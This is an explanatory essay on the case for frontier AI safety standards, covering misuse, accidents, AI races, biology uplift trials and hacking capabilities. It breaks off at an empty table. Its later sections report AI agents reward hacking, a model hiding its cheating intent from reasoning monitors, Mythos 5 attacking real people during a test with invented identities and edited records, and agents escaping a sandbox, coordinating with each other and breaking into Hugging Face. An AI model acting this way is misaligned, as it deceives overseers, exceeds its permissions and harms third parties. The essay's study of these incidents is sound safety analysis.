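# Catastrophic risk, misuse and competition in the case for frontier AI safety standards

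## What are frontier AI safety standards, and why does competition matter to them?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence system that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means a single model can write software, summarise research papers and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a recommender system that only suggests videos. A frontier AI safety standard is a requirement for how a company trains, tests, secures or releases such a model. Governments can impose standards by law, and companies can adopt them voluntarily. The case for standards rests on the possibility of very large harm. Someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, or a badly designed system might do damage that nobody intended. Competition complicates the case because safety work takes time and money, and a company that spends more on it than its rivals may fall behind.

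A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides whether and how to release it. The large American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, all of which had proposed ideas for AI legislation by December 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are close behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. In September 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

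Nobody has a precise test for which models belong to the frontier. Policymakers have mostly used computation, measured as the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act, then still in draft, set it at 10²⁵. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article for general readers, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) accept such thresholds as a first step but concede that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

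Standards can apply at several points in a model's life. Before release, a regulator can require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and to let outsiders test as well. Security rules can require the developer to protect the model from theft. After release, standards can require reports of serious incidents. Stricter standards let a public authority block a release. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026 contains most of these measures. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. Only that department could act to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

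Most of these practices are still voluntary. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework, which is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to turn such practices into law. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will matter well beyond the United States.

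### Misuse, accident and structure

Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large harm from a single event, but definitions of "very large" vary widely. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government seek to block a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that affect about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Lawmakers use figures near the lower end. As of November 2026, Baker Botts had found no catastrophe caused by an AI system, even by that lower standard, in the incident reports that leading developers had disclosed.

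Discussions of harm from AI usually distinguish misuse from accidents. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a manager's voice to talk a clerk into transferring money. An accident is unintended harm caused by a flaw in a system's design, training, testing or operation, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Preventing misuse means restricting access or deterring potential offenders, while preventing accidents takes more reliable systems and more careful engineers.

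In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objected that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes disasters caused by negligence. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage is more convenient for a debate about standards, since much of what standards require is ordinary care.

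Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, raised a larger objection. The terms "misuse" and "accident" focus on the person who abused a system or the system that failed, but these are only the last of what are often many causes. They proposed a further category, structural risk, for harm that arises from how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, or from how existing incentives shape the technology. They gave the example of European railways before the First World War. On one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and either completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. A rough test for structural risk is whether the danger would stay about the same if a careful person replaced a reckless one.

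Competitive pressure can contribute to what looks like a purely technical accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The pressure therefore came from inside the company as well as from the market, and it is unclear from this case how much of it was due to competition.

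*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts catastrophic risks into four categories by cause. Malicious use covers intentional harm. Organisational risks are accidents at the companies and laboratories that build and run AI, such as leaking a dangerous model. "Rogue AIs" covers the loss of control over systems more intelligent than people. The fourth category is the AI race, in which companies and countries feel that they must build and deploy AI quickly to secure their positions. More generally, a race is any competition in which arriving first brings a large reward, so each competitor gains from speed. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover, though this is their judgement and not the result of a calculation.

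Later classifications handle competition differently:

| Source | Deliberate harm | Unintended harm | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Part of structural risk |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organisational risks, rogue AIs | AI race |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misalignment (systems that pursue goals people did not intend) | An "amplifier" of every other risk |
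| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions | No category of its own |

Some of this is a matter of classification, but Grey and Segerie's description of competition as an "amplifier" matters for policy. A race, at least between companies, is harmful mostly because it makes someone more likely to release a model that fails or that others misuse. People who think catastrophic misuse and accidents are very unlikely therefore have much less reason to worry about the race.

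### The 2023 argument for regulation

The current regulatory case dates to July 2023, when 24 authors from universities, think tanks, AI companies and elsewhere published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It defined frontier models as highly capable models, built on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because the authors did not think any model then in use had such capabilities. They thought the next generation might, and that nobody could reliably tell in advance.

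They argued that dangerous capabilities arise unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly, though the paper acknowledges a dispute about how real these jumps are. Users also find new abilities after release. Anderljung and Korinek recall that researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when asked to think step by step. Thorough testing should catch some of these surprises, but it has since become harder to do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

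Deployed models are also hard to make safe. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023, one user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers can't just remove every dangerous ability, because the same ability often has both good and bad uses. For example, a model that finds security holes in software is useful both for fixing them and for breaking in.

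AI capabilities also spread beyond the developers who first create them. In 2023, creating a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars and running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the parameters on several websites within a week. Other advances took longer to spread. A comparable open version of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, appeared about two years after the original. Mozilla's four-month estimate for 2026 suggests that capabilities now spread faster, though it measures something slightly different.

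These problems make one another worse. If a developer releases a model without knowing what it can do, and copies get out, people may discover the danger only after the model has reached criminals or hostile governments that no regulator can control. Rules on how hospitals or police forces use AI would not help, so the authors wanted rules for developers that start before release, and perhaps before training.

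They proposed three building blocks:

- **Standard-setting.** Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them.
- **Visibility for regulators.** Disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers would let officials see what developers are building.
- **Compliance.** The options run from voluntary certification through fines to a licence, without which a developer could not release a frontier model or possibly even train one.

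Under the standards, a model's release would depend on the result of a risk assessment. A model with no sign of severe risk could be released without further restriction. A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not reduce a model's severe risks, it would not release the model. Anderljung and Korinek compare this with aviation, where a regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies and further rules cover pilots and maintenance.

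The white paper acknowledges weaknesses in its proposal. Rules written too early might lock in bad requirements. Licensing might concentrate power in the few companies that hold licences, and regulators who depend on industry for expertise might end up serving it. The scheme also assumes that leading models will stay expensive to build, because a government can supervise a handful of companies but not millions of people. The paper considered licensing potentially excessive for the systems of 2023. Some of its authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, calls readers' suspicion of bias healthy. That suspicion has persisted. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware in 2026 that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" but that the leading companies are also commercially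 vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

Governments took up the general worry within months. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government (2023) announced an agreement between the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, which covers both misuse and accidents. It assigns developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing but does not require anyone to do it. It does not mention rivalry between developers or between the countries that signed.

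### Two developers and six months

Suppose two developers each have a model almost ready for release. Each believes that six more months of testing would uncover faults worth fixing, and each would prefer that both wait. If both do, neither loses ground and their products are safer. If only one waits, its rival takes the customers and revenue, and the public gets an undertested model anyway. Neither knows what the other will do, so both release now. The risk is structural because it requires no malice, and a more cautious chief executive at one of the companies would not change much.

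A rule that binds every competitor at once could give both companies what they wanted. A believable promise to follow it might be enough if each company would gladly wait once it was sure the other would too. But if either would be tempted to jump ahead while the other waited, somebody has to enforce the rule.

Real developers sometimes delay a model even if their competitors do not. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Common Dreams reports that Amodei encouraged other companies to take similar steps but rejected a full pause, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Six weeks is much shorter than six months, and his argument about authoritarian states is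 the two-developer problem with countries in place of companies.

The two-developer case rests on several assumptions. Whether the faults are serious enough to justify the wait depends on how much a model really helps someone planning mass harm, and on whether a flawed system could cause a disaster without any such person. Lawsuits, lost customers or better public defences might restrain a careless company without new rules, or existing laws might be enough. The case also depends on evidence that developers have cut safety work to get ahead, and that governments have weakened their rules for fear of falling behind. If they have, it remains to be shown that a common rule can reach every serious competitor, in China as well as the United States, and that each can tell whether the others are obeying it.

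## How much do frontier models help people who want to cause mass harm?

Several things have to happen for someone to cause mass harm with a frontier model, and if any one of them is very unlikely, so is the catastrophe. Somebody has to want to kill or injure a great many people and be willing to work at it. That person has to lack some knowledge or skill, because otherwise the model would add nothing, and the model has to supply what is missing. The developer's safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its answers, have to fail. The attack then has to get past everyone else who might stop or contain it, including suppliers who check their customers, the police, doctors and the engineers who patch software.

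The argument for standards mostly concerns how far a model closes the gap between wanting to cause mass harm and being able to. Grey and Segerie worry that AI assistance could remove bottlenecks, perhaps letting one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. The usual measure of this is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools and information already available. A model's knowledge alone is a poor guide to its uplift. For example, a model that explains how viruses copy themselves may add little, since textbooks explain it too. Uplift also depends on the user, since a first-year student and a trained virologist need different help.

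### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 500 million people use a model, and each year one in 50 million of them, or ten people, seriously attempts a biological attack that would kill a million people if it succeeded. With only a library and a search engine, each attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, after allowing for everything that might go wrong. The expected number of deaths (the average over many imagined years) is 10 × 1/100,000 × 1,000,000, or 100 a year. If the model, without safeguards, makes each attacker five times as likely to succeed, that number rises to 500, so the model adds 400 expected deaths a year.

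A rule then requires the developer to install safeguards that deny help to three-quarters of the attackers. This prevents 300 expected deaths a year. If the government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, it should accept a cost of up to $3 billion a year for the rule. But the chance that the rule stops a successful attack in any given year is only about 1 in 3,300, so an official could enforce it for a whole career without seeing it make a difference.

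This kind of arithmetic is easy to abuse. With a large enough death toll, it can justify almost any rule, and nobody knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) complains that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best response is to measure what we can. Uplift is easier to measure than intent, because researchers can give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results.

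### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

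The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The model users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap did reach that standard among people who attended nearly every session. In a later analysis that pooled data from all the tasks, having a model made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

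It is instructive to put those figures into the invented example, although success at a laboratory task is only a small part of success in an attack:

| Attacker's chance of success multiplied by | Expected deaths the model adds each year | Expected deaths the safeguards prevent | Worth, at $10 million a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 40 | 30 | $0.3 billion |
| 2.6 | 160 | 120 | $1.2 billion |
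| 5 | 400 | 300 | $3 billion |

A rule that cost $1 billion a year would be a waste of money on the first line of the table, just worthwhile on the second and a bargain on the third. The pooled analysis gives no sign that small gains on each task multiply over a whole project, which would push the true figure down the table. Its estimate for finishing all three core tasks was about 1.3, but the uncertainty there is just as wide.

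The trial had little statistical power because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project, and the models date from mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

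The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 could not turn a novice into a virologist, but much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

For newer models, most available evidence comes from the developers. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the two thresholds it uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

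Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution and does not measure uplift. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. It applies the CB-1 safeguards to Opus 5.5 because the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that got the same conservative treatment. The company has more definite reasons for treating Opus 5.5 as below CB-2. Outside experts who tested the model found that it rarely produced new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on the abstracts, and made scientific errors that a non-specialist would miss.

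Anthropic has been less sure about some other models. In the system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 a "much less clear judgment" than before and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) went further. According to the company's assessments, Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities that they "could not find anywhere else".

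In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which participants used the model to work on hard research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. On that problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the work in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

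The participants' own estimates of how much a model helps may be unreliable. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without a model became more convinced over the eight weeks that one would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. In an outside review of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR highlighted how much it depended on labour-intensive tests.

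If the models are as useful to attackers as Anthropic fears, a lot depends on its safeguards. The company runs classifiers, small AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags one, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and in August reported a change that cut these diversions by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic finds it hard to block harmful research more precisely because it overlaps with legitimate research. For example, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

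Safeguards can also fail because they aren't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, a malicious contractor would not have needed to find a way around them.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

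Hackers need no laboratory, so a model can do much more of their work. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could find and patch flaws before others learned of them. It called this Project Glasswing, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the scheme as "differential access", which means giving a dangerous tool to defenders but not attackers. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen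 countries.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up over earlier ones, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. As the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the institute could not establish whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

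Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two abilities that people often confuse. An attacker must be able both to find a flaw in software and to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would not allow.

There is clear evidence that frontier models are getting better at writing software exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this ability, into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview could often write an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do.

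Epoch AI is much less sure how much the new model helps people find flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may come from people looking harder, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. A startup called AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had shown off, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one mainly saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better.

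The jump in exploits is the more worrying result for the misuse argument, because attackers need an exploit to take advantage of a flaw, but defenders can fix the flaw without one. Epoch AI thought that general access to such a model would force everyone to patch much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

Anthropic has since started selling similar abilities to the public, behind filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers block tasks such as writing exploits, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Defenders have benefited too, according to Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla. He says in Help Net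 Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round of work with successive Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox.

### What malicious users have done so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, finds the same autonomous use of AI among every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

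One case involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever a security product detected the malware, AI agents quickly rewrote it until the product no longer did, so each detection gave defenders less time than it used to. Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them, using AI agents for nearly all the work, broke into a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

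Anthropic tries to judge uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth of each operation. But it has no control group, and ShinyHunters had already stolen data on a large scale. The company also chose its most notable cases and can only see misuse of its own models. Still, agents that work through the night probably make thieves faster. The harm in these cases is spying, theft and extortion, which can be very expensive but is far less severe than mass death. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which may be because the safeguards worked or because weaker models were good enough.

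The same report includes biological cases. According to WDBO, an American broadcaster, unnamed people tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and someone asked for help making a virus more harmful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* makes the stronger claim that scientific researchers were using the models to develop such weapons, and calls the report the industry's first known admission of the kind. WDBO's more cautious wording seems safer. An attempt is evidence that some people may have the intent, but it is little evidence of whether the model brought them any closer to a weapon.

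### The marginal-risk objection

Many critics doubt that AI adds much danger, at least in biology. They argue that scientific papers, textbooks and videos already contain most of what an attacker would want to know, and that the hard part is the hands-on work. On this view, models should be judged by marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the critics. People with only the internet finished the core tasks about as often as people with models, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models also often gave wrong answers when a task called for exact genetic sequences or materials.

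But the trial also weakens the idea that a lack of manual skill will stop novices. Experts expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Model users also got further even when they did not finish, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Some of those who did not finish might have done so with more than eight weeks.

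The critics' argument is weaker for trained people. A biologist already has the manual skills and can tell a good answer from a bad one, and may lack only time or knowledge of a neighbouring field. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped the novices in their study. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and presumably very few of them want to kill anyone, but any who did would start much closer to success. Most of the public evidence on how much a 2026 model would help such a person comes from developers' own assessments.

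The objection that models add little to what people can already find largely fails for hacking. Attacking software doesn't depend on hands-on physical work, and a working exploit for a newly found flaw can't simply be looked up.

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. A critic can reasonably ask for proof of uplift before the government imposes burdens on everyone. A supporter can reply that proof arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by September Anthropic was releasing Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues recommend policy that changes as people repeat such tests on new models. That seems right, but somebody has to pay for the tests, which are expensive to run with 153 people in a laboratory for eight weeks.

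### Models that anyone can download

The other main objection is that rules for a few closed developers might only inconvenience honest customers, while attackers use open-weight models. Anthropic can run classifiers on Fable because every request passes through its computers, but someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

The strength of this objection depends on how good the downloadable models are. In the invented example, safeguards prevented 300 expected deaths a year because the attackers they blocked had to rely on the library again. If those attackers can download a model that triples their chances, the safeguards prevent 150 expected deaths a year. If the downloadable model is as good as the closed one, they prevent none. Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap implies that restricting any particular ability soon stops helping. People can also copy a closed model's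 abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The one case of misuse that Anthropic found involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was distillation.

One reply is that even a few months' delay can be useful. Project Glasswing depends on this, since an attacker who later gets an equally good model can't use a flaw that defenders have already patched. The reply is weaker in biology. Four months is a short time to develop a vaccine, though a long time to fix a browser, and a vaccine can't be delivered over the internet like a software update.

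Another reply is that the criminals and spies in Anthropic's cases used Claude, some of them with stolen access keys, even though they could have downloaded a free model. They presumably found Claude better or more convenient. But Anthropic would never have seen attackers who downloaded a free model instead, so its cases don't show how common such attackers are.

A government could also apply the rules to open-weight developers by requiring them to test a model before they publish it, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. This would meet much of the objection, but some of the researchers and small companies that rely on models they can inspect and adapt would lose access to the best ones. It would also do nothing about models from abroad, including the many Chinese ones, unless other countries adopted the same rule.

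## How can a badly designed or badly run system cause disaster without anyone intending it?

An AI accident may start with an objective that rewards the wrong behaviour, a test or working environment that fails to contain the system, or staff who miss or ignore warnings. In 2026 several developers and a government institute disclosed accidents involving AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody died, and the damage was mostly to computer systems. But the investigations were unusually detailed, so people debating AI accidents now have real cases to examine.

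### Objectives that reward cheating

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the agent did in its high-scoring attempts more likely. Because training depends only on the score, it also strengthens behaviour that scores well without doing the work the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known early example in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

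Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 programming tasks, and 50 of them have no solution because they were set up incorrectly. The agent can score on those 50 only by cheating, so cheating is all it learns from them, and it may carry the habit over to the other 950.

OpenAI found something similar in its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead used a flaw in the testing system to reach and copy the original, and got a high score.

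Penalising a model for cheating can go wrong in the same way, because the penalty is part of the objective. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and supervisors read it for signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it much improved. The researchers recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning.

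### Tests that reach the real world

To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to let it try dangerous things. They usually do this in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside. They often switch off the public version's safeguards to see the most the model can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection. But the sandbox is often not fully isolated, because realistic tasks need outside software and testers leave a connection open to fetch it.

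The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, which was then its normal practice in hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), seven models attempted a challenge inside simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. One involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

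In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Several design faults contributed. A mistake in some of the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It also had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time. The behaviour continued from 25 to 28 July, until a general security alarm picked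 up odd traffic and staff stopped everything within an hour.

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought its targets were part of the simulation, by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers repeatedly edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model's mistakes always favoured the conclusion that allowed it to carry on, whereas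 honest confusion should sometimes have produced the opposite mistake.

The replays were simulations, so the model's conclusion was true, although its reasons were bad. It is therefore hard to say what the same model would do if it were certain the target was real. The results do suggest that the behaviour depends a lot on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies to an agent already well on its way to an attack, so we can infer little from it about how often an agent would start toward one.

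Anthropic found four other accidents with a simpler cause. An outside partner built hacking tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which happened in January, until August, when it was assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

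The Indian Express lists Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the other companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. This is demanding because it means planning for a model that is better at finding holes in the sandbox than the people who built it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

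The most serious accident of the year combined a bad objective, weak containment and missed warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, mainly an unreleased research model, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

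Many of these agents had impossible problems. The set had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the problems. But they had read about the test online, and they reasoned that the scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their method, so the attack did nothing for their scores, and the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

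Containment failed because of an internal store of software packages, which OpenAI let the agents use to install tools. The agents left one another messages in it and exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through it. Once they could communicate, they also influenced one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

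OpenAI had several chances to stop all this:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
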